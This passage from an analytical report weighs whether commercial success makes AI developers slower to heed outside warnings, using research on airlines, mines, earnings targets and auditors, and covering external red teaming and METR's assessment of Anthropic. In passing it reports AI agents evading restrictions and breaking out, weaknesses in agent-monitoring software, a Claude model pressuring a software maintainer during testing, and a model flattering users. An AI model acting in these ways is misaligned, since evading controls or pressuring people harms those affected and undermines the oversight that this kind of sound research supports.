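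This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years, which is strong evidence that the link between profit and safety isn't simply the result of good managers producing both. The effect seemed strongest among smaller airlines, with no clear effect among the largest. If that is because large airlines can raise money easily, extra revenue may do little for safety at an AI developer that has already raised many billions.

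In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries the next year. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this difference disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

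They therefore also studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a tax holiday in 2004 for profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell at companies that gained cash and rose at companies that lost it, especially if they had heavy debts. The three events affected largely different companies, so it is hard to think of one hidden difference that would explain all the results.

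Both studies suggest that financial slack makes firms safer. But success also brings growth, which Cohn and Wardlaw mention as a possible cause of injuries, since fast-growing firms have inexperienced staff and too much work. Judging the net effect of success requires separating the effect of money from the effect of growth.

### What a boom does to a mine

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, managed to do this for American metal mines. In their model, a rise in the price of a mine's metal changes the number of accidents by

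dA/dp = (A_q + A_T·T′)·dq/dp + A_E·dE/dp

where A is accidents, p the price, q output, T safety training and E safety equipment. A_q is the change in accidents when output rises a little, and A_T and A_E are defined in the same way. T′ is negative because training takes time away from production. The part before the plus sign is positive, since a mine digs more and trains less when its metal is worth more. The part after it is negative, since a richer mine can afford better equipment. Theory alone can't determine which part is larger.

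Charles and colleagues used quarterly data from 1983 to 2015 on mines that produced any of 16 commodities. A single American mine is too small to affect world prices, so a price rise is close to a random increase in the mine's success. A 1% rise led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. If the same relationship held for large changes, a doubling of the price would mean about 11% more injuries per worker. Injuries increased most among recent hires but also increased among experienced miners. Inspectors found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price.

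To isolate the effect of money, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a higher silver price gives it cash that it can spend at the gold mine, without making an hour of gold mining more valuable. A 1% rise in the price of the metals from a mine's sister mines led to 0.021% *fewer* injuries at that mine. The true effect of money is probably larger, because a mine may receive only part of its sister's windfall.

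The mining data are the best evidence from outside AI that success can make the same firm less safe, even though it also brings slack. The mines behaved as if safety had become more expensive, because every hour of training now cost them more in lost output. Levinthal and March's success trap works the same way. Complacency seems a less likely mechanism, because one would expect it to build up slowly, whereas injuries rose within a quarter of a price rise and prices from more than a year earlier had almost no effect.

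The injured miners worked for the firms that neglected them, and nobody recorded whether the mines had received outside warnings. The study supports a link between booms and harm, but it doesn't show how a boom affects a firm's response to warnings from outsiders.

### Targets met by a penny

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied American firms that only just meet analysts' profit forecasts. Such firms have a strong reason to try hard for the last cent they need. For example, eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed the forecast for the fourth quarter of 2004 by one cent.

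UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a firm met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. In these firms, about one worker in 24 had a reported injury, compared with one in 27 in firms that missed the forecast or beat it by more. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and cuts to the kind of spending that includes training and supervision.

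People outside the firm can also be harmed. Thomas, Yao and colleagues later found that American firms released about 15% more toxins when they were close to the forecast, as UCLA Anderson Review also reports.

*Perils and profits* (Madsen, 2013) re-examined the link between profit and safety in aviation, using data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News (*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*), accidents were 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. For airlines that do badly, this conflicts with Rose's finding, which suggests they should be the most dangerous. The two studies cover different decades, and Madsen measured distance from a profit target while Rose measured profit itself.

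When a firm beats its forecast by a penny, its managers have probably spent the quarter worrying about failure, even though the firm succeeded. If AI developers behave like these firms, the danger is greatest when a target is barely within reach, and a developer far above its targets may be fairly safe. That would count against premise 2, that the firms furthest ahead are the least vigilant.

### How airlines respond to a crash

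Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve came closer to measuring responsiveness by examining whether airlines sold aircraft after an accident that left a plane beyond repair. Selling is expensive because an airline usually sells old planes at a discount and pays a premium for replacements.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable were 50% more likely to sell than the more profitable. Gaba and Greve think managers of a struggling airline fear that it would not survive another scandal, while a rich airline could.

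This is some of the best evidence for the causal claim, although it comes from another industry. But a loss-making airline may sell planes because it needs the money or has lost passengers. A crash is also far easier to notice than most warning signs, so the study covers only how airlines act on a warning, not whether they notice it.

Gaba and Greve also accept that profitable airlines are generally safer. The two findings are compatible, because a firm can respond poorly to warnings and still have fewer hazards. Suppose a rich developer removes 90% of its hazards by itself and fixes half of the rest when outsiders report them. A poor developer removes 60% by itself and fixes 80% of the rest when outsiders report them. The rich developer leaves 5% of its hazards unfixed and the poor developer leaves 8%, even though the poor developer is more responsive to reports.

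Threat rigidity theory predicts the opposite for struggling firms. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) defines a threat as an event that people expect to harm their vital interests, and argues that it leads them to consult fewer sources, concentrate decisions at the top and fall back on what they have practised most. At an AI developer, the most practised response to trouble is probably to train a better model and release it quickly. A failing developer would then be worse than a successful one at hearing outside warnings.

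Staw and colleagues based the theory on earlier research, including experiments on individuals under stress, and offered no new data. The theory also conflicts with Cyert and March's view that failure prompts a search for solutions. Both could be right if managers search after a disappointing quarter but stop when the firm's existence is threatened. The airline example suggests that frightened managers may instead concentrate on whatever they think survival depends on. Airline managers know that crashes drive passengers away, so fear may make them more careful. The leaders of an AI developer may think their survival depends on having the best model, in which case fear would not make them more careful.

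### Racing, and OpenAI's lag behind Anthropic

Racing can make caution expensive. Suppose a six-week delay costs a developer $200 million in postponed sales, and another $1 billion if a rival releases a similar model first. If the rival has a 5% chance of doing so, the expected cost of the delay is $250 million. If the chance is 40%, the expected cost is $600 million. A developer that expects the delay to save it $400 million in damages will wait if the chance is 5% but not if it is 40%. On this account, neglect depends on how close the rivals are, and a developer's own revenue matters little.

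Many people inside the companies believe a version of the racing explanation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace AI development. The signatories wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They know the industry well, but they were asking governments to act, which gave them a reason to stress how little a single company could do.

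OpenAI's position in 2026 offers a rough test. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, relayed figures from *The Wall Street Journal* showing that OpenAI's revenue grew 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, so its first-quarter revenue must have been about $4.7 billion, less than OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore overtook OpenAI between April and June, when OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble with its agents.

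A rival had just passed OpenAI, whose losses were growing and whose investors were probably disappointed. If doing worse than a rival makes managers search for problems of every kind, OpenAI's managers should have been alert. They were not, which fits racing better than premise 2. But OpenAI's revenue was still very large and rising, so this case counts only against the version of the claim that measures success against rivals or targets. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of the race, since a company can lose customers while its unreleased models are as good as anyone's.

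Racing is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's later conduct. OpenAI was still far behind Anthropic in the third quarter, when it paused work on its most capable models and shelved a model it had planned to sell. The Hugging Face break-in had happened in the meantime and may have outweighed the pressure to catch up. Anthropic postponed its next training run at the end of November, when OpenAI's revenue had been flat for about two months. That timing fits the racing explanation, because a leader loses less by waiting when its main rival is struggling, though Anthropic gave safety and security as its reasons.

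Shortage of money explains these events less well. OpenAI had raised about $180 billion, according to Wheatley, and Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, shortly before it began disclosing break-outs of its own. Google and Meta, both very rich, had similar accidents. But a developer such as OpenAI may lack uncommitted money. Wheatley thinks OpenAI needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to pay for the computing it has ordered, which could make its managers feel short of money however much it has.

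### How to recognise a deliberate choice

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thought AI leaders were neglecting security on purpose. In a post that AsiaOne quoted, DePue wrote that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition was so intense. If DePue is right, the leaders understood the danger and accepted it to stay in the race, so better information would not change their minds.

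A choice like this is hard to distinguish from inattention, even with good data. Caskey and Ozel found that there were fewer extra injuries near a profit target where unions were strong, where injuries raised insurance costs more, and where firms depended on government contracts that they could lose over a poor safety record. They suggest in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that these conditions make safety harder to overlook. But a manager who calculated the cost of each injury would also be more careful where injuries cost more.

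The mining study has a similar ambiguity. For each 1% rise in price, inspectors found 0.05% more violations that they attributed to high negligence, which means that the operator was in a position to know of the danger but did not necessarily know of it.

Deliberate choice and inattention can also occur at different levels of one firm. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve notes that top managers understand the safety consequences of buying and selling aircraft, while people lower down who cut costs may not. An AI developer's executives might similarly choose a fast schedule but overlook the risk it creates, because they don't know which checks their staff will drop to meet it.

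Outsiders seldom see the internal records that would show whether executives overlooked a risk or chose to accept it, but they can look at what changes a company's behaviour. Inattentive executives should act on a clear report of the risk even if their incentives stay the same. Executives who chose to accept the risk should respond little to the report but a lot to a larger fine or the loss of a big customer. OpenAI's greater caution after July 2026 fits both explanations, because the break-in gave its executives new information and also made further accidents much more damaging to the company.

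### Habits older than ChatGPT

Some of OpenAI's neglect began before it was commercially successful. Five people told Reuters that employees were raising security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that these reached top leaders and the board. Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. If they were right, OpenAI was already neglecting security and racing its competitors before its commercial success.

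According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the employees complained that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, under strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave. It added that it invests heavily in security.

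These internal warnings were mostly about spies and thieves, and the people who described them were recalling conversations from years earlier. They are still good evidence that success did not start OpenAI's carelessness about security, though it may have helped prolong it. A company with billions in revenue can't excuse weak controls by pointing to a lack of customers and money, but its leaders may leave those controls in place if they take the revenue as a sign that the controls are good enough.

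An old habit can also become more dangerous when the risk environment changes. OpenAI kept storing its code in much the same way, in a shared repository whose size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

Habits alone would make a developer equally slow to respond in good years and bad ones. Rose's results count against this explanation for airlines, because the same airline's accident rate changed with its profits. OpenAI also changed quickly once it had a strong enough reason. One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. The earlier neglect is therefore hard to blame on a lack of staff, because OpenAI had the engineers and was using them for other work.

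### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions about how quickly a developer responds to reports from outsiders. Researchers could test most of them by comparing response times before and after changes in growth, cash and competition.

| Explanation | A developer should respond most slowly when | Data that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
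| Commercial success | Its results have beaten its targets | Response times stay the same or shorten after good quarters |
| Racing | A rival's best model is about as good as its own, or has just overtaken it | Response times are as long with a wide lead as with a narrow one |
| Shortage of money | It has little uncommitted cash | Response times do not shorten after it raises money |
| Strain to meet a target | Its results are close to the forecast | Response times are no longer in those quarters than in others |
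| Threat rigidity | Its leaders fear for its survival | Struggling developers consult more outsiders and act faster |
| Deliberate choice | Acting would cost it more than the harm would | Executives act as soon as they see a clear estimate, with no change in costs or penalties |
| Old habits | The report is of a kind it has always neglected, in good years and bad | Response times change with growth, cash or competition |

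Since several explanations may be true at once, a researcher would need to estimate their effects together. A simple version is

log(T) = h + b₁·S + b₂·R + b₃·M + b₄·D + error

where T is the number of days between an outside report and the developer's decision about it. S is the number of percentage points by which growth beat the target in the previous quarter, R is the closeness of the nearest rival, M is the number of months the developer's uncommitted cash would last, and D is the seriousness of the reported danger. The constant h differs between developers and captures their lasting habits. The causal claim predicts that b₁ is positive, racing that b₂ is positive, and shortage of money that b₃ is negative. If b₁ were 0.01, beating the target by 20 points would lengthen a 30-day response to about 37 days.

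Testing for strain near a target would require another term for how close results were to the target, because injuries and accidents in the earlier studies peaked when results were close to it. Testing for deliberate choice would still require internal records.

A growing developer receives more reports, many of them mistaken, so its average response could slow down even if it handled serious reports as well as ever. The researcher would also have to keep unanswered reports in the data, counting the wait so far as a minimum, because leaving them out would remove the worst cases from the average. The break-ins of July 2026 probably made every developer more alert, so comparing developers within the same month would be safer than comparing the spring with the autumn.

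Much of the evidence exists outside the companies. Security researchers, banks and customers who reported a problem have dated copies of their reports and any replies. Developers' internal growth targets are harder to obtain, but analysts' forecasts could be used in place of Anthropic's targets now that it is a public company.

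## What external red teams can and cannot correct

Outsiders who warn an AI developer of a danger have often found it by chance, but a developer can also ask outsiders to look for dangers. An external red team is a group of people from outside the firm whose job is to find how its systems or safeguards fail. (The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" side plays the enemy.) Because searching is its job, a red team searches even when nothing seems wrong, so it could make up for managers who look less hard after good results.

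Several other practices resemble external red teaming, and companies often use the terms loosely.

| Practice | Who does it | What they try to find out | Step it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| External red team | Outsiders with a commission | How a system or safeguard fails | Noticing |
| Internal red team | Employees | The same | Noticing |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider, for a reward | Individual faults of the kinds the firm has listed | Noticing |
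| Capability evaluation | Employees or outsiders | How well a model does a task, including dangerous ones | Noticing and interpreting |
| Audit | Outsiders | Whether the firm's claims are true and its practices meet a standard | Interpreting |
| Government inspection | Officials with legal powers | Whether the firm obeys the law | Acting |

METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has done more than one kind of external review. With Redwood Research, it spent three weeks testing the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found weaknesses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That was an external red team in the strict sense. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 was closer to an audit, because its staff studied records and interviewed people without trying to make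 anything fail.

### Where warnings get lost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer notices 80% of the serious signs it could notice. Staff escalate half of those, half of the escalated signs come before people who can stop a product, and those people act on 60% of what they hear:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

So 12% of the signs lead to action. The developer could try to improve any of the four steps.

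| Change | Share of signs that lead to action |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| The firm notices every sign | 15% |
| Decision-makers act on every sign they hear about | 20% |
| Every escalated sign gets a hearing | 24% |
| Every noticed sign goes straight to decision-makers | 48% |

Repairing the weakest step helps most, because perfecting a step that succeeds with probability p multiplies the share of signs that lead to action by 1/p. Noticing is the strongest step in this example, so a red team that found every danger but reported its findings through the usual channel would add only three actions per hundred signs.

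By contrast, a developer that notices only 20% of signs acts on 3% of them, and perfect noticing would raise this to 15%. OpenAI in June 2026 was more like the first developer, since its staff had already seen agents doing forbidden things. Anthropic, Google and Meta look more like the second, since the break-outs there happened without the companies' knowledge.

The 48% in the table is probably too optimistic, because decision-makers would hear of 80 signs in every hundred instead of 20 and might not have time to consider them all. If they had time for only 40 and acted on 60% of those, the final share would be 24%. A red team that wants decision-makers' attention therefore has to rank its findings and leave most of them to engineers.

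### Auditors in Gujarat

Outsiders can also fail to report what they find. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement at 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians remeasured some of the same chimneys, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

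Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too were more honest under the new one, so skill was not the main reason for the difference. The plants cut their pollution in response by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

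The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show which mattered most. Two features of the setting may also have been essential. The auditors' reports went to a regulator that could shut a plant down, which gave the plants a reason to respond. And smoke can be measured twice with the same instrument, whereas two honest teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

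Nobody has shown that evaluators of AI systems falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. The pressure could have subtler effects in AI, such as milder wording or easier tests. Repeat checks would help there too, with a second team rerunning a sample of the first team's tests without seeing its conclusions. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

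### Critics who mean it

Asking an employee to argue against each release may not give a firm the same benefit as an external red team. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person really disagreed with groups in which a devil's advocate was assigned to argue the other side. Real dissent led the other members to produce more and better ideas than a devil's advocate did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the position she had been assigned.

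Nemeth and colleagues also reported that hearing a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. This is a particular risk at a complacent firm, where executives might listen to the assigned criticism, answer it in their heads and leave more confident than before.

These were short laboratory discussions in which no one's pay depended on the outcome, and they measured the ideas people came up with more than the decisions they made. They are still evidence against treating an internal red team as a full substitute for outsiders, since its members criticise because it is their job. But the same can be true of outsiders. A consultant who is paid to test a model and expects to be hired again may have no opinion about whether the firm should sell it. A developer that wanted real dissent would include some people who already think the product is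 dangerous, such as a bank employee who keeps writing to the company about fraud.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such acceleration matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors has less time to discover what each new model can do. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

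METR took no money from Anthropic, so it was financially more independent than an auditor in Gujarat, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. However, Anthropic chose its own evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company looks for in one, including expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company being evaluated.

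METR needs access from developers more than anything else. In resource dependence theory's terms, access is a vital resource that the developer controls completely, and only a handful of other companies could offer anything similar. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. A central fund like Gujarat's, which solved the problem of money, cannot supply access to a company's records.

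*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". The access covered training metrics, the computing used in each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times, while released models alone left room to argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

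*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. A check of how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and making models more capable was also planned, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have been unusually useful for assessing premise 4, because it would have compared how much computing the firm devoted to caution and to growth.

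### A factor of just under two

Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 times or three times as fast. The main published evidence is a combined score from many tests, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

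METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI added 0.8 of the old pace and other causes added 0.2. Anthropic's staff rated AI's help much higher, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. An outside view helped here because METR had less reason to be impressed. It treated the polls as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the results, many of which will be useless.

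In August, Anthropic had published its own report on the subject. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its main systems. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version that METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

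According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The otherwise trivial difference between 1.97 and 2 therefore matters. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such progress and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

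Anthropic's staff had therefore noticed the sign, and had collected the figures, made an estimate and recorded their doubts about it. METR corrected the interpretation, particularly the public version, which left out the possibility that the company had already crossed the threshold. This was METR's second such correction in six months. In May, reviewing the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

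Anthropic's wording is defensible because its central estimate was below two and METR's measure differs slightly from the one in the policy. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thought possible, then twice that pace is less than twice the fastest sustained pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, still read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

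### What Anthropic did next

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not observed such acceleration from current ones. At the end of the month, it postponed its next big training run.

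METR may not have caused all of this, although the order of events is consistent with its influence. Anthropic must have read METR's text before publication in order to redact it, which would explain why its wording to investors began to change a few days before the text came out. But the company was about to sell shares, and its lawyers had their own reasons to disclose a threshold that it was close to meeting. Its chief executive had been calling for a slowdown since September, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

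The assessment's most likely effect was to get the evidence a hearing. An estimate in a long private document is easy to ignore, but when outsiders are about to publish a figure, someone senior has to review it, if only to decide what to redact. In the invented example, guaranteeing a hearing doubled the share of signs that led to action, while noticing every sign raised it by a quarter. METR found little that Anthropic's own staff could not have found, but it may still have changed the company's position.

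### The evidence that nobody else can read

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. But METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that key measures and the analysis of possible bottlenecks are missing.

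This arrangement gives outsiders some information even when the evidence is secret. In its pilot assessment of four developers in February and March, METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. METR could not say that in November, and outsiders can use the difference to judge how much they have to take on trust.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. That is a commercial reason, and also a safety reason if you think, as the company does, that AI is advancing too fast. Outsiders can't separate the two. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research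 and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to the committee. White called the information "highly commercially sensitive" but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

Evaluators can also leak what they learn. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. Tests by outsiders can also do harm. Bot Mutiny reports that during a UK government test, a Claude model pressured a real software maintainer, although the testers found no evidence of real-world harm.

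One solution is to have evaluators work inside the company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, while keeping its right to require redactions. Confidential information is safer when it stays on the company's own computers. But the arrangement could make the evaluators less independent, because they work alongside the people they are evaluating and the company can withdraw their access.

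### OpenAI's testers and a proposal for audits

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI recruits outside testers. The company decides what kinds of experts it needs, which version of the model they will see and what instructions they get, then turns some of their findings into repeatable automated tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o's speech feature, testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and the company then built a safeguard against this.

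The same paper lists several weaknesses. Findings go out of date when the model changes, testing is expensive, and the material can distress the people who work with it. As models become more capable, testers also need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

By this account, OpenAI makes most of the choices that the Gujarat experiment took away from the plants. This matters much more when the company cites the testing as evidence that a product is safe than when it uses the testing only to improve the product, because a company that wants to fix faults gains nothing by hiring testers who miss them. Better testing would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users, since its expert testers raised doubts and the company launched the update anyway.

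In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed broader reviews, in which auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge their systems and practices against standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the best current practice, a short examination with limited access. The highest is meant to be reliable even if a developer is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want the lowest level to become normal for all frontier developers soon, and the next one up for the most advanced.

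Current external reviews are poorly protected against deception by the developer. Anthropic gave METR drafts and non-public evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's staff conceded at the time that their methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, but a method that relies on the developer's honesty gives reviewers little evidence of that honesty.

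The part of the proposal that would help most with slow responses is having auditors examine the company as well as its models. Auditors who test an office assistant can discover that it leaks documents, and by examining the company they can also discover that the form for reporting leaks has no box for people who have been harmed, or that no one is responsible for withdrawing a product.

### Few experts, and most of them friends

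METR spent about 28 person-weeks on Anthropic. Over the same period, Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees worked some 55,000 person-weeks, about 2,000 times as many. More money would not quickly close this gap, because the people who understand how frontier models are trained mostly work for the companies that train them. Anthropic offered a job to one member of METR's team during this period. The person declined, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

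Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No." The essay dates from September, before METR's assessment appeared. Gyges cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to refuse the audit. METR also discloses that several developers give it access to their models and free use of them.

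The November assessment weakens this objection but does not refute it. METR contradicted Anthropic on an important point shortly before the share sale, and itself disclosed the redactions and the job offer. A captured evaluator would probably not have done that. But a company selling shares in its future progress may not have minded the finding that its research was moving faster than it had admitted. A finding that threatened sales would be a better test of METR's independence, and the check on how Anthropic divided its computing might have produced one.

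### What a clean report is worth

Red teams examine what a developer gives them. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks inside one company, and METR was uncertain how it related to wider abilities. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. The company would not learn from any of this work that thieves had found a new way to use its products against pensioners. Much of a developer's risk environment lies outside the firm and can change soon after testing ends, so red teaming is a poor substitute for reading letters from banks about fraud.

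A narrow test can also do harm if it reassures people. Suppose an executive thinks it equally likely that a safeguard is weak or strong. A thorough red team would find a weak safeguard's fault 80% of the time. If it finds nothing, the executive should lower her probability that the safeguard is weak from 50% to 17%:

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

If the testers had two days and an old version of the model, and had only a 10% chance of finding the fault if it was there, she should lower it only to 47%. In both cases she will hear that outside experts found no problem. A series of clean reports could therefore mislead people, just as a series of releases without incident can. Testers can guard against this by stating how likely they were to find a serious fault if there was one. They can estimate this by having someone plant a few faults for them to look for.

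### Who has to answer

OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses METR and Redwood Research found in its monitoring, at least those that affected systems in use. METR has not verified this. This lack of follow-up is typical of voluntary testing and is its weakest point, because a red team usually has no right to come back and check, and nobody at the firm has to explain a decision to do nothing.

A developer could change this by contract, even if the testers were no cleverer than its own staff. It could promise that a named executive would answer each serious finding in writing within 30 days, and that the testers could publish the finding and the answer, without details that would help attackers. The executive could reject the advice, but she would have to consider the harm before continuing. A failure to act would then be a recorded choice to accept the risk, which outsiders could later hold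 against the company.

A company can also break or withdraw such a promise. When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Unless the law gives evaluators a right to be there, an AI developer can send them home, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

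Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them, and suggested that Congress subpoena the rest. In Britain, Byrne (2026), who chairs the parliamentary committee, replied to Anthropic's refusal the day it arrived, in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that some of the material should not be published, but wrote that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

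## Rules that force a developer to respond

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents in a cybersecurity test were getting round their restrictions, but advised that the test could continue. An external red team could have told them little they didn't already know. A rule that any such test stops until a named executive approves a restart might have led them to act differently.

These rules apply once someone has noticed a sign of changing risk. Different rules help with different steps of the developer's response, and someone can usually override them.

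| Remedy | Step it mainly repairs | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Preset threshold with a required action | Interpreting and acting | Executives, who can also rewrite it |
| Authority to halt work | Acting | Whoever can order a restart |
| Risk officer or internal audit reporting to the board | Interpreting | The chief executive or the board |
| Protected channel for staff | Interpreting, by getting a sign to someone senior | Managers who can dismiss the person using it |
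| Duty to report incidents | Acting, because outsiders will ask questions | Whoever decides what counts as an incident |
| Insurance | Acting | Executives who would rather pay a higher premium |

### Thresholds and the people who can move them

A preset threshold pairs a test result with an action. The developer chooses both before it knows which model will reach the threshold or what a delay would cost, so staff have less to argue about when a test gives a worrying result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the commitments that developers' policies share.

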